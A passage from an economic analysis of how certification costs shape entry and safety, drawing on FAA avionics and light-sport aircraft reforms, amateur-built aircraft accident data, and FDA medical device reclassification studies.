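In the example this is 0.5 divided by 3.5, so the rule breaks even if one user in seven moves. That share falls as the alternative gets more dangerous. If the alternative's risk is 10 in 10,000, the benefit is cancelled when about one user in nineteen moves, while at 1.5 in 10,000 half of all users would have to move. If the alternative is no riskier than the certified product was before the rule, displacement can't raise total harm, however many people move.

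The relevant *r*ᵤ is the risk that people who move face from the product they move to. The average risk of existing uncertified products may be a poor guide to this. If a developer stops certifying a product but otherwise leaves it unchanged, its users might stay at about the old risk of 1 in 10,000 and lose only the improvement that the rule would have brought. They could be much worse off if the developer strips out safety features to cut the price.

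Some users will end up with no product at all. If a share *g* goes without and faces a risk *r*ₙ as a result, total harm rises when:

$$s(r_U - r_1) + g(r_N - r_1) > r_0 - r_1$$

Suppose 10% of users move to the uncertified product and another 10% go without. If the product is a leisure item and going without it is harmless, total harm falls from 10 to 8. If it treats an illness, and going without treatment carries a risk of 6 in 10,000, total harm rises to 14. These totals leave out the enjoyment or convenience people lose when a harmless product disappears.

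To apply this to a real rule, an analyst needs to know the risk in the certified channel before and after the rule takes effect, the risk to people who move to the alternative, the risk to people who go without, and the size of both groups. The analyst also needs to know how many people moved because of the rule rather than for another reason, such as a fall in the alternative's price. Predicting the shift requires data on the margins, sales and assurance costs in the choice model, which companies usually keep private.

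The risk from uncertified products is likely to be the hardest to measure. Often nobody knows how many people use an uncertified product, and its maker may have no duty to report harm. Even with perfect reporting, there may be too few harms to estimate the risk precisely. Among 20,000 users at a risk of 4 in 10,000, the expected number of harms is 8, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 3 to 14.

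### When approval raises demand

The analysis so far has counted only the added cost of a stricter rule, but such a rule could also make the certificate more valuable. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, asked whether safety regulation also changes what consumers believe about products. Their 2009 working version, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, describes how such regulation could increase the products' use.

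In their model, neither the firm nor the regulator knows a product's true quality, though the firm has a better idea. The firm can run up to two public trials before it applies, and the regulator demands a higher expected quality than the firm would. Suppose a firm's private experience amounts to 4 successes in 10 trials and the regulator's threshold is 0.41. The firm's estimate of 0.40 is too low, but one more success would raise it to 5 out of 11, or about 0.45. A firm with a weaker product, at 3 in 10, would need two successes in a row. The regulator sees only the new trials and must infer which kind of firm it faces, so it makes some mistakes. Without the regulator's veto, neither firm would pay for trials.

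Buyers in the model learn about quality by using products, and they keep their current product longer when the alternatives are uncertain. The trial results reduce this uncertainty for approved products, so buyers switch to better ones sooner and use more of them. This can happen even if approval does little to improve average quality and buyers have no particular dislike of risk.

The argument is mainly theoretical. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Marc Law linking state food regulation in the United States with higher consumption of the regulated foods, but acknowledge that those laws did not impose the kind of approval they model. They also leave out sudden safety disasters and many of the costs of regulation. The benefit depends on buyers trusting the regulator and being able to get the trial results cheaply. Because the model has only one firm, it can't show directly that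 more firms would enter, although Rogers cites the 2010 paper for the view that approval encourages entry.

A stricter rule would attract developers to certification if it raised demand enough to outweigh the extra cost. In the starting case, if a stricter rule raises *K* from $10 million to $14 million and sales don't change, certified profit falls to $2 million and the developer leaves for the uncertified channel. The developer stays if the stronger certificate raises certified sales by more than 12.5%. In a market half the size, sales would have to more than double. The cost effect should therefore dominate in small markets. The demand effect is most likely to outweigh it in large markets where buyers fear serious harm and can't judge the risk themselves.

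A trusted certificate also changes the total-harm calculation if it draws users out of the uncertified channel, because they benefit from leaving that channel as well as from the safer product.

A developer's choice also depends on how much evidence buyers already have. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, the first pieces of information reduce uncertainty the most, and each later one does less. Evidence also costs steeply more as the risk to be ruled out gets smaller. Introducing a credible check where buyers had almost no evidence could plausibly increase both sales and market entry. Tightening a certificate that buyers already trust is more likely just to raise costs, unless a scandal has destroyed that trust and the stricter rule can restore it.

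## Certified and uncertified equipment in small aircraft

In the mid-2010s, the owner of a home-built aircraft in the United States could buy an electronic attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banking, climbing or diving, for less than $2,000. The owner of a factory-built Cessna could expect to pay many times as much for an instrument that gave similar information. Both aircraft used the same airspace, but the Cessna's instruments had to be certified, and a small number of sales had to cover a large fixed cost.

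### A large fixed cost and few buyers

In 2017, Bill Stone, a senior business development manager at the avionics maker Garmin, gave rough figures for this cost in *Cheaper, safer, better*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). He estimated that a product might cost "a couple million" dollars to develop under consensus standards, which an industry committee writes and the FAA accepts. Getting a TSO authorization for the same product might cost $8 million to $10 million for aircraft under 6,000 pounds, and covering every aircraft under Part 23, the FAA's rules for small aeroplanes, could cost $20 million.

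| Route | Total cost | Extra cost | Extra per unit at 500 sales | Extra per unit at 5,000 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus standards | about $2m | none | none | none |
| TSO, aircraft under 6,000 lb | $8m to $10m | $6m to $8m | $12,000 to $16,000 | $1,200 to $1,600 |
| TSO, all Part 23 aircraft | $20m | $18m | $36,000 | $3,600 |

The table assumes that Stone's certification figures include development costs. If they don't, the extra cost for the lighter aircraft is $8 million to $10 million, or $16,000 to $20,000 per unit at 500 sales.

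Even at 5,000 sales, the surcharge is more than half the price of a $2,000 instrument. To get it down to $200, the maker would have to sell 30,000 to 40,000 units. Dividing the certification cost by a fixed number of sales also understates the problem, because adding $1,200 to the price drives some buyers away and leaves the rest to cover the same cost.

Much of the extra cost came from software. According to AOPA, mechanical instruments were fairly simple to approve, but instruments containing software also needed evidence about the code under DO-178.

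Stone said that the more expensive product would perform no differently as far as a user could tell. Garmin had an interest in cheaper approval. The evidence that DO-178 requires is meant to prevent faults too rare for a pilot to notice in ordinary use, so Stone's claim could be true even if the certified product were somewhat more reliable.

But the existing instruments were not very reliable either. Many small aircraft used gyroscopes driven by a vacuum pump, and pilots expected these to fail, so they practised flying without them. A new instrument with less evidence behind it could still be safer than the one it replaced.

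Some owners did pay the higher prices. From about 2007, Aspen Avionics, Garmin and others sold certified electronic displays for roughly $10,000 to $20,000 plus installation, and tens of thousands went into aircraft such as the Cessna 182 and Beechcraft Bonanza. Owners of cheaper aircraft, such as the Cessna 172, had no practical way to replace their old instruments. They generally couldn't fit an uncertified display as their main instrument, so they usually went without. In the total-harm calculation, these owners belong to the share *g*, and the relevant risk is flying with an ageing gyroscope.

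### How the G5 and D10A reached certified aircraft

Garmin first sold the G5 for experimental aircraft. It is a small display that shows attitude, airspeed, altitude and turn information, with a four-hour battery. Dynon's EFIS-D10A, another small electronic display, also started in the experimental market. The FAA later approved both displays for certified aircraft, although neither had a TSO authorization.

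The FAA allowed this by reinterpreting its existing rules, without a new law or regulation. According to AOPA, the agency's leadership had come to accept that if cheap instruments improved safety in home-built aircraft, there was little reason to keep them out of certified ones. Garmin designed the G5 to specifications from ASTM International, a standards organisation, and tested the finished box against them, but did not have to provide the usual evidence about the code inside. Stone argued that testing from the outside is enough because the G5 is a simple device. That argument gets weaker as a product gains functions, because the number of situations to test grows quickly.

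The FAA also relaxed its requirements for production approval. It had applied the same standard to an attitude indicator for a Cessna 172 as to a full display system for a Boeing 737, but it began to scale its requirements to the risk, at least for simple equipment in aircraft under 6,000 pounds. Garmin already had a quality system that met the stricter standard, so it gained less from this change than TruTrak and Trio, two autopilot makers that had sold only to the experimental market. Meeting the stricter standard could have required them to invest millions of dollars. This fits Rogers's point that newcomers may pay more than established firms for the same approval.

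Part of the new approach became written policy in July 2016. The FAA's *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction* describes a simpler approval route for safety equipment that the rules do not require an aircraft to carry, such as terrain warnings and additional attitude indicators. The FAA had already tried this with angle-of-attack indicators, which warn pilots that a wing is close to stalling. Because this equipment is optional, a pilot whose unit fails is usually no worse off than one who never had it, unless the pilot has come to depend on it or it gives misleading information.

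Approvals outside that policy were still mostly case by case in 2017. AOPA and the Aircraft Electronics Association were working with the FAA on a written policy to make these approvals more predictable.

The certified G5 cost a little over $2,000, close to the price of the experimental version. AOPA estimated that a comparable instrument for certified aircraft would previously have cost tens of thousands of dollars. That comparison is inexact because many older displays did more than the G5. The small difference between the two G5 prices is better evidence, and it suggests that the new approval route added little to the product's cost.

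Adoption is much harder to measure. Manufacturers generally don't publish sales figures, and AOPA could say only that the G5 was probably among the main beneficiaries. Estimating how many accidents were prevented would require knowing how many units were installed, which instruments they replaced, and how often those instruments had contributed to accidents.

The FAA also reformed how it approves whole aircraft. On August 30, 2017, it replaced many of Part 23's detailed design requirements with required safety outcomes, and it later accepted a set of ASTM standards as one way to comply. AOPA considered this reform almost irrelevant to the G5 and D10A. The FAA reported that the reform was helping manufacturers reduce costs. However, in *Redefining light sport*, published in mid-2026, AOPA still said that certifying a new Part 23 aircraft takes many years and tens of millions of dollars. If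 that is right, the reform left a large fixed cost in place.

### The accident record of amateur-built aircraft

A buyer who finds certified aircraft too expensive can also get an uncertified one, either by building it, usually from a kit, or by buying one that another amateur built. Kits have offered more speed and efficiency than older factory designs at a much lower cost. By 2012 the United States had nearly 33,000 amateur-built aircraft. They made up almost 10% of the fleet used for general aviation, which covers most civil flying outside the airlines.

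*The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that these aircraft had about 15% of general aviation accidents in 2011 and 21% of the fatal ones. They tend to fly fewer hours than other aircraft, so the difference is larger per hour. Plane & Pilot's *Amateur-Built Safety* gives the study's accident rates for 2010 and the share of accidents from each cause over the previous decade. The last four rows below combine these rates and shares, so they are approximate.

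| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Amateur-built | Other general aviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 21.17 | 9.49 | 2.2 |
| Fatal accidents | 5.27 | 1.56 | 3.4 |
| Engine-related | about 4.9 | about 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Loss of control in flight | about 4.9 | about 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Fuel-related | about 2.1 | about 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Weather-related | about 0.3 | about 0.5 | 0.7 |

Engine trouble and loss of control account for around 60% of the difference in total accidents.

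Australia had a similar record. *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), compared amateur-built aeroplanes with similar factory-built ones doing similar flying from 1988 to 2010. The amateur-built aircraft had three times the accident rate and more than five times the rate of accidents causing death or serious injury. More than half of their accidents began with a mechanical problem, mainly a complete or partial engine failure, and a quarter involved loss of control. Collisions with terrain, hard landings and runway excursions were also more likely to cause serious injury in amateur-built aircraft than in factory-built ones, so the ATSB advised builders to think about protecting the occupants.

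*Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025), a more recent study in the journal *Safety*, covers only fatal accidents that began with an equipment failure. Between 1989 and 2023, the share of fatal accidents that began this way was twice as high in amateur-built aircraft as in type-certificated aircraft. In type-certificated aircraft, 67% of these failures were in the propulsion system. Airframe failures were the largest group in amateur-built aircraft, at 36%, and most of them involved an error by the builder or manufacturer.

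The ATSB, by contrast, found that structural failures rarely started accidents. The two results probably differ because the ATSB counted accidents of every severity. A pilot can often survive a forced landing after an engine failure, but is much less likely to survive the loss of a wing, so airframe failures make up a larger share of fatal accidents than of all accidents.

### Why certification explains only part of the gap

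The doubled figure in *Safety* is a share of fatal accidents, so it understates the difference in risk per hour. The study cites equipment failure as the start of 8% of general aviation accidents as a whole. If the same share held for fatal accidents in other aircraft, the share for amateur-built aircraft would be 16%. At the NTSB's accident rates, that gives about 0.12 fatal equipment failures per 100,000 hours in other aircraft and 0.84 in amateur-built aircraft, a nearly sevenfold difference. Yet this would explain only about a fifth of the gap in fatal accidents. Most of the rest would have to come from how people fly and maintain the aircraft, or from design features that make errors more likely or more deadly.

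Builder error is also hard to attribute to a lack of certification. Someone assembling their first aircraft can make mistakes that a factory has learned to avoid by its hundredth, whether or not a regulator has approved the design. FAA certification would catch some of these mistakes, since it covers production as well as design, but a competent manufacturer without any approval might catch them too.

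The safety record of amateur-built aircraft also includes a lot of test flying that the record of ordinary certified aircraft does not. Every newly completed amateur-built aircraft has to go through a test period, known as Phase I, often with its builder at the controls. The manufacturer of a certified aircraft does most of the riskiest testing on a few prototypes before customers fly the type. The NTSB examined accidents during Phase I and on first flights separately, and recommended that the FAA verify that owners had completed the tests. Testing can't account for the whole difference between the two records, however, because the ATSB found that mechanical failures remained significantly more common in amateur-built aircraft after Phase I.

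Pilots may also be new to the aircraft they are flying. In the Australian accidents, pilots of amateur-built aircraft had significantly more flying experience overall than pilots of factory-built ones, but significantly less in the type they crashed. Even two aircraft built from the same kit can differ in their systems and handling. As Plane & Pilot explains, a second-hand buyer may have little written information about the aircraft and none of the knowledge the builder gained while making it. Suitable instructors can also be hard to find. Better training could reduce these accidents without changing how the FAA approves aircraft.

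Some accidents have little to do with whether the aircraft's design was certified. In September 2011 a pilot in North Carolina died shortly after taking off in an amateur-built Velocity RG that had probably not flown for at least 18 months. Its last annual inspection had been in 2008, and that May mechanics had given the pilot a list of faults to correct, including a jammed part in the turbocharger. The NTSB blamed the pilot's decision to fly with known mechanical problems.

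Other differences could make the raw comparison understate the risk of amateur-built aircraft. They have fewer weather-related accidents, perhaps because their owners fly mainly for pleasure and can wait for good weather. Certification may also prevent some accidents that investigators attribute to pilots, since a certified design must pass flight tests, while an amateur's design may stall more abruptly.

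The threefold difference in fatal accidents is therefore a poor estimate of certification's effect, though it would be surprising if certification had no effect. It also doesn't measure the risk to people who would switch to uncertified aircraft if certified ones became more expensive, since a well-trained pilot in a well-tested kit aircraft could face a much lower risk than average.

### A cheaper category for factory-built aircraft

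Manufacturers of light-sport aircraft certify their own compliance with consensus standards, while amateur-built aircraft face no design standards. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023) reports that the fatal accident rate of light-sport aeroplanes since 2011 falls between the rates of amateur-built and small type-certificated ones. The FAA limited the two comparison groups to single-engine piston aircraft with fixed landing gear, which makes the comparison fairer than one with the whole fleet.

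The FAA took this ranking as confirmation that it had set the right level of rigour when it created the category in 2004. The evidence doesn't quite establish that, because light-sport aircraft also had to be light and slow, and may have had different kinds of pilots. It does suggest that a factory following agreed standards can do better than amateur builders without the expense of a type certificate.

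The FAA assessed 14 light-sport aircraft manufacturers for a 2010 report and found that most could not fully substantiate their statements that their aircraft met the standards. It responded by introducing regular audits. The manufacturers may have done the work but kept poor records, or the missing evidence may have mattered little for small, slow aircraft. Either way, a good accident record did not show that self-certification was working as intended.

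The 2004 rule limited most light-sport aircraft to 1,320 pounds, so until recently few could compete with the faster kits. The limit also prevented some safety improvements, and the FAA granted 11 exemptions after finding that extra weight would allow significant improvements. By January 2023, manufacturers had produced 5,321 light-sport aircraft in more than 200 models, a modest number compared with the amateur-built fleet.

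The FAA's MOSAIC rule, short for Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification, widened the light-sport category in July 2025. It removed the weight limit and admitted aeroplanes with up to four seats, speeds of up to 250 knots, retractable landing gear, and electric or turbine engines. An aeroplane must still be able to fly at 61 knots in its landing configuration without stalling. According to AOPA, the industry expects compliance to take a small fraction of the time and expense of Part 23 certification.

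One aim of the FAA's rule on light-sport aircraft was to draw people away from amateur-built aircraft. According to the agency's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* page, the rule should improve safety partly by making light-sport aircraft "a more attractive alternative" to less regulated aircraft. The regulator hopes that lowering the cost of meeting a standard will reverse displacement by moving buyers out of a category with no design standard.

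The same rule also makes home-built aircraft more attractive. Kitplanes' *MOSAIC Is Here*, written for people who build their own aircraft, notes that pilots with a sport certificate, which is easier to earn than a private licence, can now fly many more home-built aircraft. An owner who did not build the aircraft can now do its annual inspection after taking a 16-hour course, whereas previously a mechanic had to do it. Sport pilots can also now fly older certified aircraft such as the Cessna 172, which gives buyers another inexpensive option.

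Some manufacturers may also use the new category to avoid type certification. Australian Flying's *Tecnam Outlines Plans for MOSAIC* (2026) reports that the Italian manufacturer Tecnam planned to reassess its existing airframes and modify some for a new light-sport family. Whether the rule saves lives therefore depends partly on which aircraft buyers would otherwise have chosen.

Suppose the new aircraft have 3 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, and that the NTSB's rates describe the risks people would otherwise have faced. Every 100,000 hours of flying that moves from amateur-built aircraft to the new ones then prevents about 2.3 fatal accidents, while every 100,000 hours that moves from other aircraft adds about 1.4. Total deaths would fall as long as less than about 1.6 hours came from other aircraft for every hour from amateur-built ones. At 4 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, that limit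 would drop to about half an hour, so the result depends heavily on how safe the larger and faster models prove to be.

The FAA did not publish an estimate of these movements in the cost-benefit summary of its 2023 proposal. It expected little additional cost from noise standards, training and other provisions, and described the safety and recreational benefits as possible. It had no data to estimate cost savings. The FAA's final rule, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), presents the changes as "broad regulatory relief" supported by the safety record of light-sport aircraft, which were built under the old limits.

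### The first months under the new rule

The aircraft provisions took effect on July 24, 2026, eight days after the FAA's acceptance of the new standards did, according to Australian Flying's *FAA Administrator accepts MOSAIC standards* (2026). The next day, Van's Aircraft, best known for its kits, delivered the first aeroplane, an RV-12 whose buyer planned to lease it to a flight school in Tennessee, according to Ryan's *First MOSAIC-Compliant RV-12 Delivered at AirVenture* (2026).

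This sale provides little evidence about displacement. The RV-12 already qualified as a light-sport aircraft under the old rules, and without the RV-12, the flight school would more likely have used another factory-built trainer than an amateur-built aircraft, which the FAA restricts to non-commercial flying.

Newer products show more clearly what the rule allows. *Sling Announces MOSAIC-Compliant 2M Trainer* (Ryan, 2026) describes a two-seater with a gross weight of 1,540 pounds, 220 pounds above the old limit for land aircraft. Entirely new designs will take longer. *Cosmic Unveils Four-Seat Electric Airplane* (Ryan, 2026) gives a target of 2028 for the prototype's first flight and 2029 for deliveries.

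Accident data will also take years to accumulate. Manufacturers built fewer than 300 light-sport aircraft a year on average under the 2004 rule. If they now sell 300 a year and each flies 100 hours annually, the first year's aircraft will fly 30,000 hours in their first year of service. At 3 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, that means about one fatal accident. After five years, the growing fleet would have flown around 450,000 hours and had 13 or 14 fatal accidents, enough for a rough comparison with other aircraft. To learn whether the rule had drawn people away from amateur-built aircraft, the FAA would also need to ask buyers what they would have flown otherwise.

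## Approval costs and new entry in medical devices

The FDA has sometimes moved one type of medical device to a lower risk class while leaving similar types in their original class. Researchers can compare the two groups afterwards, so these decisions show the effect of assurance costs more clearly than the aircraft record does. Rogers made this comparison for reclassifications between 1980 and 2015, tracking patents, new products, new firms, prices and reports of harm.

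### How Rogers compared device types

Rogers studied two kinds of FDA reclassification. The first moved device types from Class III to Class II, which let makers use the cheaper 510(k) process instead of premarket approval. The FDA did this on its own initiative for 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and lithotripters, which break up kidney stones with shock waves. The second, mainly in 1996 and 1998, moved types such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I and dropped the 510(k) requirement for them.

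A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because patenting tended to grow over these decades whether or not the FDA changed a device's class. Rogers therefore subtracted the change among similar types that the FDA had left alone:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{reclassified}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

If submissions to the FDA rose from one a year to five among the reclassified device types, and from one to two among the others, the estimated effect of reclassification would be three more submissions a year.

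The result depends on good comparison types, so Rogers used three sets. The preferred set pairs each reclassified type with two others that had similar figures in the five years before the move. The second contains devices for similar ailments, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved down. The third contains types that the FDA reclassified later.

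The method would still fail if the FDA had picked device types that were about to grow anyway. This is less likely because the FDA decided slowly. The agency took about ten years to announce the move for daily-wear lenses, largely because the key evidence was in manufacturers' confidential approval files. Rogers also found no sign that the groups were diverging in the decade before the moves. The main analysis leaves out moves that manufacturers had petitioned for, because patenting in those device types jumped in the year of the announcement.

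### More patents, products and firms

The table gives Rogers's estimates from the preferred comparison. Except for prices, the figures are per device type per year.

| Outcome | Before, Class III to II | Change | Before, Class II to I | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (not significant) |
| Products submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | no data | no data |
| New firms | 0.07 | +0.42 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
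| Price of procedures using the device | $1,653 | +6% (not significant) | $147 | −27% |
| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.89 (borderline) | 0.21 | −0.43 (borderline) |

Moving device types from Class III to Class II raised patenting by about 140% and submissions by about 315%. Entry by firms that had never submitted a device before rose by 600%, from one such firm every 14 years for a typical device type to one every two years. Submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA review, compared with about 50% among the most experienced, which fits the idea that fixed costs and delay are hardest on newcomers.

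Submissions jumped immediately, while patents rose gradually, so some of the early submissions were probably for existing products that their makers had held back or sold only in Europe. Lower assurance costs seem to have brought finished products into the certified American market as well as encouraging new inventions.

Moving devices from Class II to Class I raised new entry by 72%, but this figure uses a different measure of entry, the number of new firms filing patents. Rogers used patents because makers of Class I devices rarely have to submit anything to the FDA, though a patent may never lead to a product.

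Rogers also reports that the second kind of move cut the price of outpatient procedures using the devices by 32%, but this is a difference in logarithms and corresponds to a fall of about 27%. The estimate covers only 15 device types, ten of them for blood tests, and the insurance data include just two years of prices before the moves. Rogers used a language model to decide which procedures depended on which devices. When human coders decided instead, covering 48 device types, the fall was about 13%. Prices probably fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

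### Whether patients came to more harm

Rogers concludes that serious adverse events did not rise significantly after moves from Class III to Class II. The evidence for this is weaker than that on entry. In the preferred comparison, reports of hospitalisation did rise significantly, by about three a year from a base of one every four years. The other two comparisons showed similar increases, but these were too uncertain to rule out chance.

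More reports don't necessarily mean that each device became more dangerous, because there were many more products on the market. To measure the risk per use, Rogers would have had to divide the reports by the number of times doctors used the devices, but only 3 of the 12 device types could be linked to procedures in the insurance data. The study therefore can't rule out that this kind of move made devices less safe.

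After moves from Class II to Class I, serious events fell relative to the comparison types. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61 to 71% lower than they would have been without the move. The table shows a fall of 1.77 reports a year from a base of 0.14. Reports can't fall below zero, so they must have risen much more in the comparison group than among the reclassified types.

Fiedler pointed to a likely reason in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, slides responding to an earlier version of the study. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of these moves took place. The earlier counts were so low that similar trends before 1996 are weak evidence that the groups would have stayed similar afterwards. If the new reports affected the two groups differently, a change in record-keeping could look like a change in safety.

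The December 2025 version of the study includes several checks on this:

- Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell after the moves, even though the 1996 change did not affect them.
- For the 15 types with usable procedure data, the decline remained after Rogers divided the reports by the number of procedures.
- Recalls followed similar paths in both groups for about seven years, then fell among the reclassified types by roughly half relative to the comparison group. Recall records begin only in 2000, so they provide no baseline from before the moves.

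These checks make it less likely that the whole decline comes from the change in the database, but they don't show how large the improvement was.

### The loss of a legal defence

Less review could make devices safer if it exposed their makers to more lawsuits. FDA approval can protect makers against claims under state law through a defence called preemption. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Rogers cites a legal review that found that, before 1996, almost every court accepted this defence for Class II devices as well as Class III. Moving a device to Class I removed both the review and the defence, so liability could replace some of the regulation, as in Shavell's theory. Moves from Class III to Class II left the defence in place, which would explain why they didn't make devices safer.

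The differences between larger and smaller firms fit this account. After the moves to Class I, the probability that a firm filed at least one patent mentioning safety rose by more than 150% among larger firms and by less among smaller ones. Serious events also fell less among smaller firms, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy. But Rogers had asset data only for publicly listed companies, so the comparison left out most start-ups.

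In 2015 the FDA dropped the 510(k) requirement for more than 200 further types of Class II device. Most of their makers had already lost the defence. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years, but neither serious events nor recalls changed significantly. This supports Rogers's view that liability, rather than competition, produced the earlier safety gains, and is also reassuring about deregulating low-risk devices in general.

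The timing of the earlier moves is a problem for this account. The US Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996, the year of the first large group of moves. Makers might therefore have faced more lawsuits even if the FDA had left their devices in Class II. One of Rogers's comparison groups is device types that stayed in Class II until 2019, and their makers would have lost much of the same protection. The loss of the defence therefore does not easily explain a safety gain relative to that group.

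Since *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008, makers of Class II devices have kept the preemption defence mainly where the FDA has set special requirements for that type of device. Moving other Class II devices to Class I today would probably resemble the 2015 episode, in that more firms would enter the market and liability would change little.

Rogers also finds that reclassification was safer for older technologies, whose makers and regulators had already learned how the devices tend to fail. For moves from Class III to II, the estimated effect on safety turns from harmful to beneficial when a device type is about 30 years old, and more than 80% of current Class III types are older than that. For moves from Class II to I, the threshold is about 63 years. These thresholds are too imprecise to serve as rules. With another measure of serious events, the relationship with age was only borderline significant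 for moves from Class III to II and not significant for moves from Class II to I.

All of these devices were established types that the FDA considered relatively low-risk for their class. Fiedler doubts that the results for Class III apply to the rest of that class, because the devices the FDA moved down had very different profiles from those it left there. For moves to Class I, Fiedler asks why the FDA had originally classified the devices differently from their supposed matches. The study offers little guidance on what would happen if a regulator stopped reviewing a new kind of device whose ways of failing were still unknown.

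### Estimates of approval costs

The usual figures for the cost of FDA review come from a survey of 204 American companies, reported in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010). Taking a 510(k) device from concept to clearance cost an average of $31 million, including $24 million for FDA-dependent or FDA-related stages. For premarket approval, the average was $94 million, including $75 million for those stages. On these figures, moving a device from Class III to Class II would save a company about $51 million in those stages.

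The survey's averages probably overstate the FDA-related cost of a typical device. The FDA-related stages include clinical trials, some of which a careful company would run anyway. Two trade associations distributed the survey. Most respondents were early-stage companies with a single family of products, and the median respondent had only 33 employees. Makower and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the averages suggests these companies were working on novel devices that needed clinical data, which many 510(k) submissions do not require. PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but did not assess the survey's method.

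The survey's comparison with Europe has a similar weakness. Respondents reported an average of 54 months from first contact with the FDA to premarket approval, compared with 11 months for the equivalent process in Europe. The FDA's own average, measured from the formal filing, was about nine months. According to FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010), an FDA spokesman called the comparison "apples to oranges" because companies approach the FDA earlier in development than they approach European reviewers. The spokesman also warned that a response rate of about 20% could have biased the results.

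The averages are a reasonable guide to what venture-backed start-ups spent on novel devices around 2010, but not to what an established company pays to clear a modest variation on an existing product. Rogers cites them as background, and the estimated effects on entry and patenting do not depend on them.

### The cost of going first

The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device may pay more than those that follow. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that pioneers of high-risk devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than later entrants, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern roughly estimates that this delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market, which would be about $6.6 million on Makower's average of $94 million.

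The delay also shortens the time the pioneer has the market to itself. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, an earlier version of Stern's research put the loss at 16 to 21% of that time.

Approvals seem to have been slow largely because nobody had yet settled what evidence the FDA would accept. The novelty of the technology had little to do with approval times. In an earlier version of the paper, Stern (2014) found that formal FDA guidance cut approval times for later entrants by about 40%. A pioneer therefore pays to help work out requirements that also benefit its competitors.

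Small firms are less able to pay for this. Stern's 2014 version reported that financially constrained firms were 25 to 52% rarer among pioneers than among later entrants. Small firms might avoid going first for other reasons, such as a lack of clinical contacts, but the pattern matches Rogers's finding that inexperienced firms responded most when the FDA relaxed its requirements. The pattern also suggests that a regulator could encourage entry by publishing clear guidance early, without accepting weaker evidence.

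### What testing is worth to buyers

Cheaper approval can leave patients worse off if it means less testing, because doctors use test results to choose devices. Suppose a new heart device has a 60% chance of being better than the existing one, with a benefit worth $10,000 per patient, and a 40% chance of being worse, with harm equivalent to $20,000. Without further evidence, doctors would expect switching to cause a loss of $2,000 per patient, so they keep using the old device. If a trial shows which device is better, they can switch only when the new one is, for an expected gain of $6,000 per patient. But patients have to wait for the trial, and some devices never reach them because the trial costs too much.

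Grennan and Town (2015) estimated this balance for high-risk cardiovascular devices in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, a working paper published in revised form in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They compared outcomes under American rules with those under the European rules of the time, which required less testing. Their findings were consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American tests. They then modeled supply, demand and testing to estimate how much testing would maximize total benefit. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum, while Europe would have gained from more testing. Better monitoring after sale could have increased the benefits further.

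This is the strongest case here for strict review, although it relies on a model and on one group of devices. It is compatible with Rogers's results, because doctors can learn a great deal from a trial of a new heart implant but very little from another review of a well-understood hospital bed. Together, the two studies support strict testing for new, high-risk products and lighter review once experience has accumulated.

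### Withdrawals and delays under Europe's stricter rules

The European Union has since made its reviews more demanding. Its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and in force for new devices since 2021, requires stronger clinical evidence and puts many existing products in a higher risk class. Makers of devices already on sale must also have them certified again. Private organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The Regulation changed the rules for the whole industry at once, so there is no obvious group of unaffected devices for the kind of comparison Rogers made.

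The most alarming figures come from a survey by MedTech Europe (2022), the manufacturers' trade association. It covered companies with an estimated 60 to 70% of market revenue, and more than half of respondents planned to reduce their range of products. According to Critical Catalyst's *Availability of Medical Devices in Europe After MDR Implementation*, the companies planning cuts intended to discontinue 33% of their devices. If half of all companies planned cuts and every company had a range of the same size, that would be about one device in six overall, not a third.

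The companies were also reporting plans, and they had an interest in more lenient deadlines. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk ones and the end of 2028 for most others, provided that their makers applied for certification by May 2024. Some of the planned withdrawals may never have happened, and others may still happen.

Industry surveys also provide most of the evidence on delay. In 2022, MedTech Europe reported that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, twice as long as under the old rules. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, cite 19 to 22 months from the association's 2024 survey. They point out that the median times for each phase add up to about 24 months for large companies whose technical documents need review, so the reported total may be too low for those companies.

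The 2024 survey covered companies that had certificates or applications in progress, so it missed any that had given up. Among those it covered, small firms did not consistently wait longer. They waited a median of three months for review of their technical documents to begin, compared with six for large companies, and the review itself took 14.3 months, compared with 13.7.

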